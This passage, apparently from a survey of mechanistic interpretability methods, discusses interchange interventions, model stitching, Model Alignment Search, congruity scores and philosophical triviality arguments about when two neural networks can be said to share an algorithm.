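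The experiments also show that agreement depends on the distribution of swaps. Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, then compared it with reduced versions that kept only some of the 512 units in its second hidden layer. One version kept the 256 units whose activations varied most. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the original and reduced networks gave the same answer 99% of the time. When the chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. An IIA score is therefore incomplete without the distribution of swaps, and two networks' scores can be compared only if both were measured with the same distribution.

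Comparing networks on the same individual swaps also makes small differences easier to detect. In one such comparison, two of the reduced versions differed by 3.3 points. The simple method's error bound of 6.7 points was too large to establish which was better, but the method that accounts for variation had a bound of 1.6 points, which was small enough.

Researchers can also test more of the swaps that seem likely to fail, then weight the results to correct the bias this introduces into the score. Suppose one type of swap makes up 10% of the intended distribution. If researchers devote 30% of their tests to that type and draw the other 70% as usual, it makes up 37% of the tests. They then weight each result of that type by 0.10/0.37, or about 0.27, and every other result by about 1.43. This method helps to find failures, but it can be inefficient when failures are rare. For the version that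 kept the 256 most variable units, it roughly doubled the number of swaps needed to establish agreement above 90%.

Asiaee also tested circuits for IOI in GPT-2 small by copying activations from an intact prompt into a corrupted one and measuring how much of the correct name's lead this restored. A circuit of three name-mover heads restored 96.4% of the lead, and a 13-head circuit restored 97.2%. By contrast, the three heads in *Same behavior, different mechanism* were all subject-inhibition heads. The two studies used different interventions and scores, so their results don't contradict each other, but which heads form a small circuit evidently depends on the test.

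An error bound cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity. Asiaee emphasises that the method addresses estimation (how accurately we know a score), not identification (whether the proposed explanation captures the network's causal structure). A spurious match can have an IIA of 99% with a very small estimation error.

### Testing where the candidates disagree

A different kind of guarantee comes from listing possible explanations and eliminating those that make wrong predictions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026), another recent preprint, tests this approach on networks that read images of three digits. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left of the other two digits if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The network must determine whether the selected digit is at least 5.

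In the images available to the auditor, large digits are always red and small ones always green. A network could therefore classify each digit as large if its shape indicates a large digit, if its colour does, if both do, or if at least one does. With four possible rules for each of three digits, there are 64 candidate explanations, all of which fit these images perfectly.

Networks trained only on such images learned to use colour. They answered 100% of new images of the same kind correctly, but the intended shape-based explanation mispredicted the results of 52% of the interventions that changed at most two features of an image. For example, if a green pointer selects a green 3, recolouring the 3 red changes the answer of a network that uses colour, but not of one that uses shape.

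Khanzadeh and colleagues' procedure finds the smallest intervention for which the remaining candidates make different predictions, runs it on the network, and discards the candidates whose predictions were wrong. It repeats this until the remaining candidates make the same predictions for every intervention up to a chosen size. Each yes-or-no result can at best halve the list, so distinguishing 64 candidates takes at least six interventions in the worst case. The procedure never needed more than six, and those results were enough to predict the outcomes of all 21 interventions that changed one or two features.

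This is an efficient way to distinguish two networks with equal accuracy. In one example, a network that reads colour and one that reads shape gave opposite answers to each of the first four interventions. The two behave the same only on the original images, so changing the inputs is enough to tell them apart. Distinguishing networks that agree on every possible image would require intervening on their internal states.

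The guarantee holds only if the correct explanation is among the candidates. To test what happens when it is not, the experimenters built networks in which one internal unit encoded the pointer's size but had no effect on the output, which depended on the pointer through another route. In all 64 candidate explanations, the output depended on this unit. Swapping the unit's value would have shown that all 64 were wrong, but the procedure never tested this swap because every candidate predicted the same result.

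The guarantee was false in every run that allowed up to two changes when it was meant to cover such internal swaps. Testing twenty more random interventions revealed the error in 93% of cases. Researchers who compare two networks against a fixed list of algorithms should therefore also test some swaps on which all the algorithms agree.

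## Swapping activations between two networks

The tests described so far examine each network separately. A more direct comparison is to insert an internal value from one network into the other and check whether the second network behaves as if it had produced the value itself. If this works in both directions, the two networks' values are interchangeable.

Copying raw activations from one network to another usually fails because which neuron represents what is an arbitrary result of training. It can work between a network and a specialised version of it, since both start from the same weights. *Weight Patching* (2026) copies activations, untranslated, from a specialised language model into its base model on the same input to see which components carry the specialised behaviour. Networks trained independently need a map from one set of activations to the other.

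### Model stitching

The oldest version of the test replaces all the layers up to a chosen one. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) joined the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another. They trained a linear "stitching layer" between the two parts and left all other weights unchanged.

The last layers came from AlexNet, which misclassified 43% of images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The error stayed at 43% when another network trained on ImageNet supplied only the first layer, and rose to 50% when it supplied the first five. When the early layers came from a network trained to recognise places, the error rose from 43% with one layer to 65% with five. Without a stitching layer, the error was over 99%.

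Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, turned this into a measure of similarity. If A supplies the top layers and B the bottom ones, the stitching penalty is

penalty = min over s of Loss(A_top ∘ s ∘ B_bottom) − Loss(A),

where s ranges over a family of simple maps, usually linear ones. A penalty near zero means that A works about as well with B's lower layers as with its own.

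Bansal and colleagues found low penalties at every layer for image classifiers that differed only in their random initialisation. They also compared a network trained on labelled images with one that had learned most of its layers without labels. The penalty never exceeded 3 percentage points, although centered kernel alignment (CKA), a standard similarity measure, varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers. They took such results as evidence that successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

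### Why a successful stitch can mislead

Networks 1 and 2 from the sum example can be stitched together perfectly without a stitching layer. On (1, 2, 3), the middle layer of Network 1 holds S = 3 and c = 3. The last step of Network 2 adds the two numbers it receives, so it returns the correct answer, 6. This works for every other input and in the opposite direction. Stitching replaces the whole layer and checks only the answers to ordinary inputs, so it doesn't reveal that one network adds a and b first and the other adds b and c first.

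Another problem is that a trained stitching layer may learn part of the task instead of translating between the networks. Lenc and Vedaldi had noted that if a representation determines the input, some map always converts it into any other representation, so a match is informative only if the map is simple. Bansal and colleagues tested whether their linear maps were simple enough by stitching an untrained network to a trained one. The stitching penalty was high, especially at later layers.

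This control does not cover two trained networks that rely on different information. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network to recognise handwritten digits by shape and another to classify images by background colour. They then trained and tested the stitching layer on images in which each digit always had the same colour. At every layer they tried, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone.

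The colour network might have passed on information about shape that it did not use itself. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained a sender on plain coloured squares and stitched it to a network trained on grey digits. The stitched network classified the squares with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit network's 99% on digits. Even random vectors worked if they formed a separate cluster for each class. An ImageNet classifier reached 97–100% accuracy when these vectors were stitched into its later layers, compared with 76% on real images.

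Smith and colleagues think the stitches succeeded largely because the senders' activations were already well clustered by class. A linear map can send ten linearly independent cluster centres to any ten points, so it can match the sender's classes to the receiver's in any order. They confirmed this by stitching a digit classifier to itself and successfully training the stitching layer to give each digit the next digit's label, which worked particularly well in later layers.

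Smith and colleagues acknowledge that these experiments depart from ordinary stitching, because the stitching layer learned a different task from the receiver's. But the experiment with coloured digits used the standard procedure. Hernandez, Dangovski and Lu (2022) report another odd result in *Model Stitching*. They reached high accuracy when they stitched late layers of one network into much earlier layers of another, which should have failed if the stitched layers had to be at the same stage of the computation.

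One remedy is to train the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead of the correct labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing outputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) objects that this can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that don't affect later layers, and proposes training the stitched network to reproduce the receiver's activations from the stitch up to the second-to-last layer.

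### Model Alignment Search

Swapping only part of a layer is more informative than replacing all of it. Suppose Network 2 is processing (1, 2, 3), and we replace its T with the S that Network 1 computes for (4, 5, 9). Network 2 then adds 9 to its own a and returns 10. This matches neither the S-model's prediction of 12 nor the T-model's prediction of 15, so S and T are not interchangeable.

In *Model Alignment Search* (2025), Satchel Grant extends this kind of partial swap to trained networks, by adapting DAS to work across two or more of them. For networks A and B, the procedure is:

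1. Choose a layer in each network and a number k of coordinates to exchange.
2. Give each network its own alignment map, R_A or R_B, which is a rotation combined with a single scale factor.
3. Run A on the base input and B on the source input, and record the activations h_b and h_s.
4. Apply each network's map to its activations, and replace the first k coordinates of A's with B's.
5. Convert the result back with the inverse of A's map, and let A continue from there.
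6. Compare A's output with the output that the source value should produce, and adjust both maps to make agreement more likely.

With Π again keeping the k chosen coordinates and setting the rest to zero, the new state of A is

h′ = R_A⁻¹[(I − Π)R_A h_b + Π R_B h_s].

If the researcher doesn't name a variable, the k coordinates should carry everything that affects behaviour, and A should continue as B would have on the source input. If she names one, such as a count, the correct output is what would follow if only that variable had changed.

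The training objective averages the loss over swaps in all four directions:

Loss = ¼ (L_AA + L_AB + L_BA + L_BB),

where L_AB is the loss for swaps into A from B, and L_AA and L_BB are for swaps within one network. The success measure is IIA on swaps that were not used in training. Grant reports the direction with the lowest score, so a match that works in only one direction doesn't count.

The swaps within a network restrict what the maps can use. Suppose B outputs a number that it stores in one neuron, and a second neuron holds a copy that doesn't affect the output. A stitching layer could read the copy, pass it to A and score perfectly. With k = 1, Model Alignment Search could not use the second neuron alone, because swapping its value within B would leave B's output unchanged.

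This method also needs only one map per network, so comparing ten networks takes ten maps, whereas stitching them in every direction takes 90. Grant's experiments compared only two networks at a time, so this saving is untested.

### Results for networks that count

Most of the experiments used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, with 128 numbers in their hidden state. In the main task, a network reads 1 to 20 object tokens and then a trigger token, after which it must produce one response token for each object, followed by an end token. A swap succeeds only if the network gets every predictable token right afterwards. Grant trained the maps on 10,000 swaps and tested them on 1,000 others.

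GRUs that differed only in random seed could exchange states using four coordinates, with scores similar to those of DAS within one network. Stitching worked nearly perfectly with a rank-two map, which passes all the information through two dimensions. This doesn't make stitching the better test, because it replaces the receiver's whole state. The map only has to produce one workable state for each behaviour, whereas the coordinates inserted in a partial swap have to be compatible with whatever the base input left in the others.

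Grant also compared the method with CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA). RSA measures how far apart a network's activations are for each pair of inputs, then correlates these distances between networks. For GRUs with different seeds, RSA gave a low score to the layer that represents individual tokens, although swaps there succeeded. But this is weak evidence against RSA, because the score rose almost to its maximum when Grant used an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

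The comparison between GRUs and two-layer transformers is more persuasive. Swaps between their hidden states mostly failed, while CKA and RSA suggested greater similarity. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) had already found that recurrent networks keep a running count, whereas shallow transformers recompute the count from earlier tokens at each step. Changing a transformer's hidden state at one position therefore does little to change its later behavior. The failed swaps reflect this known difference in how the two kinds of network solve the same task.

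That result applies to swaps at a single position. Grant also describes a stepwise version, which swaps the states at every position up to a chosen point and can transfer information between networks that recompute it. So whether two networks' states are interchangeable depends on which states the experimenter swaps.

### The same variable in a different code

Other GRUs learned variations of the counting task. Some had to produce the number of objects modulo 4, and others had to round it to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a count variable in networks trained on each variation, but the counts did not transfer freely between networks trained on different tasks.

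Two networks can therefore match the same high-level variable even if its values cannot be swapped between them. Suppose Network A stores a count n as the number n along one direction, while Network B stores it as √n. DAS can find the count in both networks because swaps within each one work perfectly. But rotating and rescaling cannot turn √n into n, so swaps between the networks fail. If the scale factor from B to A is 3, a count of 9 arrives correctly as 9, but a count of 4 arrives as 6.

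Model Alignment Search is stricter in this respect than matching both networks to one algorithm, because matching allows each network its own encoding. This difference matters for moving a value or an edit from one network to the other, but it may not matter for finding out whether the two networks use the same variables.

Grant also compared counting GRUs with GRUs trained on arithmetic. The arithmetic networks read sequences such as "3 4 + 3 = 7, + 11 = 18, − 5 = 13", where the first 3 is the number of operations. They have to track the number of remaining operations and the running result. The count from the counting networks was more interchangeable with the number of remaining operations than with the running result.

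Part of this gap arose because the running result went up to 20, while at most ten operations could remain. Restricting the running result to values from 1 to 10 raised its score considerably, but the score was still lower than the one for remaining operations. In this single toy setting, the networks may therefore represent numbers differently when they count down than when they add.

A final experiment used copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek language model, which Grant trained further on either toxic or non-toxic text. Swapping states worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic model and a non-toxic one. For non-toxic models, swaps worked about equally well with either kind. The two kinds of model also write different text, so the lower scores when they are paired cannot be attributed specifically to a difference in mechanism.

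### When only one network can be changed

Neuroscientists can often record a brain's activity but not set it precisely, so they can't swap activations into it. Grant's counterfactual latent MAS, a variant for such cases, uses recordings in place of the missing experiments. For swaps into the inaccessible system, it adds a penalty that keeps each swapped state close to a recorded state with the right variable values. Grant and colleagues used a similar penalty to reduce divergence in DAS. For example, if a swap should change the system's count from 3 to 5, the target is a state recorded when the count was 5.

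The total loss combines this penalty with the ordinary loss for swaps into the accessible network. To test this variant, Grant treated one of two counting GRUs as inaccessible during training and intervened on it afterwards. The variant did better on swaps into that GRU than either a behavioural stitch trained only on swaps into the accessible network or a map trained only to match recorded states. It also did as well as the full method on swaps into the accessible network.

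A researcher could train the maps this way for a real brain but could not verify them without a way to stimulate its neurons. Grant suggests optogenetics, which uses light to control neurons, for this final check.

### What interchangeability leaves open

Researchers can swap values between networks without specifying a complete algorithm. They only need to know what the receiving network should do after the swap. If they swap everything that affects behaviour, it should produce the source network's output. The test is therefore useful when nobody has a good hypothesis about how either network works.

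But when no variable is named, the swap may transfer only the final answer. In the sum example, rotating each middle layer by 45° gives a coordinate proportional to the total, which is S + c in Network 1 and a + T in Network 2, with the same constant factor in both. Taking this coordinate from Network 2 on (4, 5, 9) and inserting it into Network 1 on (1, 2, 3) makes Network 1 return 18, Network 2's answer. Swaps in all four directions succeed for every pair of inputs, even though the networks add the numbers in different orders.

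The counting task is more demanding because the network may read more objects after the swap. The inserted state then has to produce the right behaviour for several possible continuations, so a finished answer would not be enough. In Networks 1 and 2, only the final addition follows the middle layer, so we have to name S or T to distinguish them.

A successful swap of one variable doesn't show that two networks carry out the other steps in the same way. Suppose Network 4 stores S and c, as Network 1 does, but has memorised the answer for each of the 190 possible pairs of values instead of learning to add them. Swapping values of S between the two networks, in either direction, causes no errors. The networks share a variable and its encoding, but they use it differently. They could also compute S differently, since the swap replaces its value after it has been computed.

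The learned maps can also be too powerful, as with DAS. Restricting them to scaled rotations helps, but *Model Alignment Search* acknowledges that it cannot guarantee that the exchanged coordinates contain only activity relevant to the behaviour, and tries to reduce the problem by keeping k small. Swaps within each network might not expose a spurious match either. If both networks contain a parasite feature for the same variable, and the two features have matching scales, swaps could succeed in all four directions even though neither network uses the variable.

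## Testing for a shared algorithm without naming it

If researchers don't name a variable, swapping values between two networks may show only that the networks reach the same final answer. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to decide whether two networks share a high-level algorithm without naming any variables or writing the algorithm down. They call this problem interpretive equivalence.

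If a reliable test showed that a small language model and a large one shared an algorithm, researchers could save a lot of work by studying the small one and applying the results to the large one. The test might also show that part of the computation for a task too complex to describe, such as predicting the next word, is the same as the computation for a simpler task.

### Comparing sets of implementations

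The XOR experiments showed that one network can match several algorithms, so Sun and Toneva compare sets of networks. An implementation of an algorithm is any network that the algorithm correctly describes, and two algorithms are equivalent if they have the same implementations. In the sum example, Network 3 implements both the S-model and the T-model, but Network 1 implements only the S-model, so the two algorithms are not equivalent.

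The theory describes each network with three causal models:

- A circuit reproduces the network's output on the task, using variables that hold real numbers. It need not be minimal, so it can include parts that do nothing.
- A representation is an abstraction of the circuit in which the layers form a chain. A linear map must convert each layer into the network's output, and another must convert the output back into the layer, both with an error below some δ.
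- An interpretation is a high-level model that abstracts the circuit and whose output differs from the circuit's by less than some η.

Sun and Toneva prove that interpretive equivalence reduces to behavioural equivalence unless the level of description is fixed. Any two behaviourally equivalent networks share the trivial algorithm. Both are also abstractions of a larger network that runs them side by side and averages their outputs. If each has an unused variable, an invertible function can translate between their states by packing one network's variables into the other's unused variable.

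The side-by-side argument works only because the proof restricts interventions to the input and output. Suppose such a network runs Networks 1 and 2 on (1, 2, 3), and we replace S with 9, its value on (4, 5, 9). One half returns 12 and the other returns 6, so their average is 9, whereas the S-model predicts 12. Researchers must therefore specify the permitted interventions as well as the variables and the alignment maps.

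### The congruity score

Nobody can list every implementation of an unknown algorithm. Sun and Toneva instead start from a network and alter components that don't matter for the task, on the assumption that each altered version still uses the same algorithm. If two networks share an algorithm, the versions of one should look no more like each other than like versions of the other. The procedure is:

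1. Make two versions of each network by altering unimportant components.
2. Run the versions on the same inputs and record their hidden activations.
3. Check whether a version of the first network is at least as close to the other version of that network as to a version of the second.
4. Make the same comparison with the two networks' roles exchanged.
5. Repeat these steps many times. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of comparisons in which the first and second networks are closer to their own versions.

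The result is

congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If each network is always closer to its own versions, p₁ and p₂ are both 1 and congruity is 0. If the two sets of versions are indistinguishable, each comparison is like a coin toss, so p₁ and p₂ are about ½ and congruity is about 1.

The distance between two networks depends on how well linear maps can convert their activations into each other. If X₁ and X₂ hold the activations from all the layers being compared, then

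d_repr = max( min_P ‖P X₁ − X₂‖, min_Q ‖X₁ − Q X₂‖ ),

where P and Q are linear maps that don't lengthen any vector. Taking the larger of the two errors means that conversion has to work in both directions.

The sum example shows why altering unused components helps. Network 1's middle layer holds S and c, and Network 2's holds a and T. On random digits, linear regression from either layer to the other explains only two-thirds of the variance. But if each network also has a dead neuron that holds b, regression predicts each layer perfectly from the other, even though the networks still add in different orders. Replacing the dead neurons' values with values from unrelated inputs removes this false similarity. Each network is then closer to its own versions than to the other network's, and congruity is correctly 0.

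This works only if the researcher identifies the unused parts correctly. Sun and Toneva note that finding individually unimportant components is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. However, if a network holds two copies of the same value, each can look unimportant even though altering both would change the computation. The choice of components to alter also determines the level at which the procedure compares the networks.

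Another weakness of the formula is that p₁ and p₂ can cancel out. Suppose the first network's versions are nearly identical, while the second network's versions all lie at the same distance from them, each in a direction perpendicular to the others. Any two of the second network's versions are then about 1.4 times as far from each other as from the first network's versions. This makes p₁ equal to 1 and p₂ equal to 0, so congruity is a perfect 1 even though the two sets don't overlap. Reporting p₁ and p₂ separately would reveal the problem.

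### Six ways to recognise a permutation

Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it. Four sort the list first, and one of these then checks that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates. One of them replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

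The researchers compiled each of the six algorithms into a transformer, then trained 100 networks of various shapes to respond to interventions as that transformer did. All 600 networks had at least 96% accuracy. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms and 0.01 between that group and the other two algorithms.

These results support reading the score as a degree of similarity, since the sorting algorithms share a first step and differ afterwards. They also show that the method can recognise a shared algorithm across very different architectures. But the networks were unusually favourable cases, because their training had forced them to follow the intended algorithms. The procedure also had 100 varied implementations of each algorithm, which researchers don't have for an ordinary trained model.

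### Applying the score to language models

Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on indirect object identification (IOI). They made ten versions of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside its IOI circuit with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. They compared activations on 200 sentences. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

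They conclude that Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B are interpretively equivalent on this task, so studying the smaller one would be enough. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that Pythia models of different sizes tend to use the same algorithm, even though larger models use more components.

The families differ less clearly here than in the permutation task. Both have name movers and induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. The main known difference is in the copy suppression heads, which make the model less likely to repeat a word. These heads hurt performance in the original GPT-2 circuit by suppressing the correct name, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia by suppressing the incorrect one. One could describe this as a different algorithm or as a variation on the same one.

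GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. A better test would include two families known to share an algorithm, or models within one family known to use different ones. Some results also don't fit the division by family. Pythia-160M was unexpectedly congruent with GPT-2 medium, and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name movers might explain this.

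The permutation test doesn't fully validate this use of the score, because it compared separately trained implementations, while the IOI test compared altered copies of one model. An altered copy might stay closer to its original than to any other network, which would make congruity low even between models that share an algorithm. The high scores within families suggest that this did not happen in both directions. But if the alterations changed one model a lot and another very little, p₁ and p₂ could cancel out. Sun and Toneva report only the combined scores, so readers can't check whether this happened.

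The last experiment compared two tasks within GPT-2. In one, the model had to name a word's part of speech after seeing examples such as "tree: noun, run: verb". In the other, it predicted the next token in 100 sentences from the web. Congruity between the tasks was 0.48 with all next tokens included. It was no higher for articles and prepositions, but it was significantly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for sentence-ending punctuation. Sun and Toneva had expected this, because predicting such tokens depends mostly on syntax.

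The control score of 0.48 is higher than the sorting algorithms' average of 0.43, although nobody would conclude that GPT-2 predicts all words by identifying parts of speech. Running both tasks on the same network probably raised the score. A congruity score therefore needs a baseline from the same task and the same kind of model, as interchange intervention accuracy does.

### What the theorems establish

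Sun and Toneva also relate representation similarity to the distance between algorithms. They define this distance, d_interp, as the largest distance from any implementation of either algorithm to the nearest implementation of the other. The interpretive compression κ of an algorithm is the largest distance between any two of its implementations. A detailed algorithm with a single implementation has κ = 0, and the trivial algorithm has the largest κ because every network that solves the task implements it.

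The theorems make four main assumptions:

1. A small change in a circuit causes at most a proportionally small change in its representation. The constant of proportionality is Lip.
2. The two networks' outputs differ by less than Δ on the task.
3. The distance between implementations depends only on some measurable summary of their variables.
4. The network's activations determine that summary to within an error ω, and small differences in representation imply small differences in the summary.

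The upper bound also requires at least one implementation of the second algorithm, in the first network's architecture, to have a good enough representation. It is then

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ.

Similar representations therefore guarantee similar algorithms only when the other terms on the right-hand side are also small. If each algorithm's implementations lie up to 10 units apart, identical representations guarantee only that d_interp is at most 20, even with no other errors. Sun and Toneva expect κ to be large in their permutation networks because many components contribute nothing to the algorithm, so we can learn little about that experiment from the bound.

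The lower bound is meant to show the reverse, that networks with very different representations cannot have nearly equivalent algorithms:

d_interp ≥ [ d_repr − (δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ) ] / (Lip + 1).

However, a lemma in the same paper implies that this lower bound on a distance is never positive, so it is uninformative. By definition, each network's layers are within δ of a linear copy of its output, and the two outputs are within Δ of each other. By the lemma, d_repr is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ, which makes the numerator zero or negative.

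The problem comes from requiring the output to nearly determine every layer. In Network 1, the middle layer determines the total, but a total of 6 could come from S and c being 3 and 3 or 4 and 2. Layers that hold intermediate steps therefore tend to have a large δ, and these layers distinguish one algorithm from another.

A third theorem links these distances to the congruity score:

p₁ ≥ 1 − Pr[ distance to own version > κ₁ + ε ] − Pr[ distance to other network < d_interp − ε ].

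As published, the theorem allows any positive ε. This cannot be right, because a large enough ε makes both probabilities zero, which would force p₁ to be 1 even when the two sets of implementations are identical and p₁ should be about ½. The argument works if ε is at most half of d_interp − κ₁. The theorem then applies only when the distance between the algorithms is greater than the spread among the first algorithm's implementations.

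### Similar representations, different computations

The standing objection to all such methods is that a layer's activations don't determine what the network does with them. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove a version of this for networks with two linear layers, which compute W₂W₁x from an input x. Changing only W₂ changes the output but not the hidden activations. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, changes the hidden activations while the output stays the same. Braun and colleagues could make the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant without affecting performance on the task.

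Their result concerns networks with different input–output behaviour, but the same problem arises for two algorithms with the same behaviour. Network 4 looks up the total in a memorised table, but comparing only the layer that holds S and c would not distinguish it from Network 1. Sun and Toneva compare several layers together, which helps if the table has its own neurons and the comparison includes them.

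Braun and colleagues also tested linear prediction between hidden layers, a measure close to Sun and Toneva's. How well one network's layer predicted the other's depended less on whether the two networks computed the same function than on whether their hidden layers carried information irrelevant to the task. Altering unused components removes some of this information, but not the information that shares a component with something the network needs.

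Representation is more closely tied to task in some networks. Braun and colleagues studied two-layer linear networks that fit the training data. They proved that in the networks most robust to noise in their weights, the data determine the hidden layer up to rotation and reflection. If training favours such solutions, similarity between trained networks may be more informative than the elephant example suggests.

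In *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026) provide some evidence that computation and representation are related in practice. They trained a network to predict the similarity of two layers' activations from the weights and architecture that produce them, and it worked on models outside its training data. But they note that different computations may produce similar representations, and that similarity measures emphasise different properties. Some measures compare the overall arrangement of activations and others only which inputs are nearest neighbours, so congruity could change with the measure.

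*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that if two representations are similar by its definition, they are equally useful for every task whose answer the input determines. This result covers what later layers could compute from the activations, but does not show what they actually compute.

The objection is that whatever distinguishes two implementations may not be recoverable from the activations. Sun and Toneva's theorem largely assumes this problem away, because its fourth assumption is that the difference is recoverable. The permutation experiment is better evidence, because congruity did separate algorithms that solve the same task.

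Congruity also never tests how the important components affect the output. It alters only components that should not affect the output, then compares activations, so a high score is correlational evidence about the important components. Congruity is therefore most useful for choosing which pairs of networks to investigate. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that interpretive equivalence doesn't identify the shared algorithm, so researchers would still have to propose one and test it with interchange interventions.

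## Constraints that keep the test from being trivial

A claim that two networks share an algorithm depends on a test of whether each network implements it, and the test is useless if every network passes. Philosophers encountered this problem decades ago when they asked what it takes for a brain or any other physical system to run a program.

### Rocks and walls that run programs

In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed list of states according to rules. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, applies the argument to a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so we can divide its history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven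 stages that share no physical state. If the odd-numbered stages stand for A and the even-numbered ones for B, the rock goes through the same sequence as the automaton, ABABABA. Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, the text of a 1990 address, similarly claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

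Chalmers replies that one matching history isn't enough. If the automaton's rules take state A to state B, any system state that stands for A must lead to one that stands for B, including under conditions other than the actual ones. This applies to every transition in the rules, even those the actual history never shows. The rock fails because a slightly different environment could have sent it into a state that stands for nothing.

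But Chalmers also shows that a modified argument survives this reply. Putnam also claimed that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements every automaton with those inputs and outputs. This is true, counterfactuals included, of any such system that keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays wherever it is set. Each possible record can stand for the state the automaton would have reached after those inputs, and other dial settings can stand for any states this leaves out. For example, a machine that always outputs zero would, with a record and a dial, implement an automaton that tests whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

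Chalmers's solution is to describe computations with automata whose states have parts. Each part corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and the parts can vary independently. The system then has to respond correctly to every combination of their values, which very few systems do. Shagrir objects that one system can still implement several automata at once under this theory. Similarly, the XOR networks matched two algorithms.

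Interchange interventions seem to supply the structure that Chalmers requires. Swapping S in Network 1 changes one part of its state while c stays the same, so the experimenter runs the counterfactual instead of inferring it from a history. If each variable has its own neurons, the network also has the separate parts he requires. This version of the test can rule out most candidates, as when it ruled out 52 of the 56 formulas in one XOR network.

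### How a free choice of map brings the problem back

With an alignment map, the parts no longer have to be separate regions, because each new coordinate can depend on every neuron in a layer. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues call the theorem about unrestricted maps an even stronger triviality argument than the philosophers' versions. The theorem assumes that each layer's activations determine the input, so each layer contains something like Chalmers's record of inputs.

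Putnam concluded that functionalism, which defines mental states by a system's internal organisation, would reduce to behaviourism, which considers only inputs and outputs. If the maps are unrestricted, mechanistic equivalence likewise reduces to behavioural equivalence.

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) describes a more general way for a causal claim to become trivial. In its example, Sofia believes that A causes B, and predicts that setting B to 5 will leave A's distribution unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes as well. Sofia objects that he must have intervened on A too, and asks him to try again. When he gets the result she predicted, she counts it as confirmation. But her prediction would come true even if B caused A, because she accepts an action as an intervention on B only if A stays the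 same.

Jørgensen and colleagues call such an interpretation circular. They prove that under a circular interpretation, any causal model that fits the ordinary data is also correct about interventions, so no experiment can refute it. They also prove that any interpretation meeting four desirable conditions is circular, so experiments can refute a claim only if its interpretation fails at least one of those conditions.

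Interchange tests risk circularity because distributed alignment search (DAS) defines "setting S" by training a map until swaps produce the outputs that the S-model predicts. If the map is a rotation, the test can still fail, because the same rotation has to work for every swap, including swaps outside its training data. But a map flexible enough to fit each swap separately can hardly fail, so its success is no evidence for the S-model.

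Geiger and colleagues define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps. They are inclined to accept even the unrestricted class as a minimal definition, so they do not conclude that such matches are false. A contrived map still gives a researcher real control over the network, because she can set one of the algorithm's variables without disturbing the others. But they argue that a true claim of implementation may explain very little, depending on the purpose of the explanation.

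Searle thought that a stricter definition of implementation, such as one requiring causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. It would not have answered his deeper objection, which was that an observer assigns computational states to a physical system rather than discovering them there. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* lists a dozen philosophers who responded to the triviality arguments, generally by adding constraints on what counts as an implementation. Interpretability researchers have done much the same.

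### Limiting the class of maps

The most common constraint is to allow only linear maps. One argument for this is that each layer of a network begins with a linear operation, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Neuroscientists give a similar reason for using linear maps between brain recordings and models. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) also uses only linear maps, because a match under a non-linear map shows less. The paper adds that researchers can then compare the size of a linear edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

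Requiring the map to be linear may not be the right constraint. Geiger and colleagues note that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive, while others consider them too restrictive. Both criticisms apply to networks. A linear map can make Network 2 match the S-model by using a dead neuron that holds b. And if a network stores a variable in an onion-like code, a rotation cannot isolate it.

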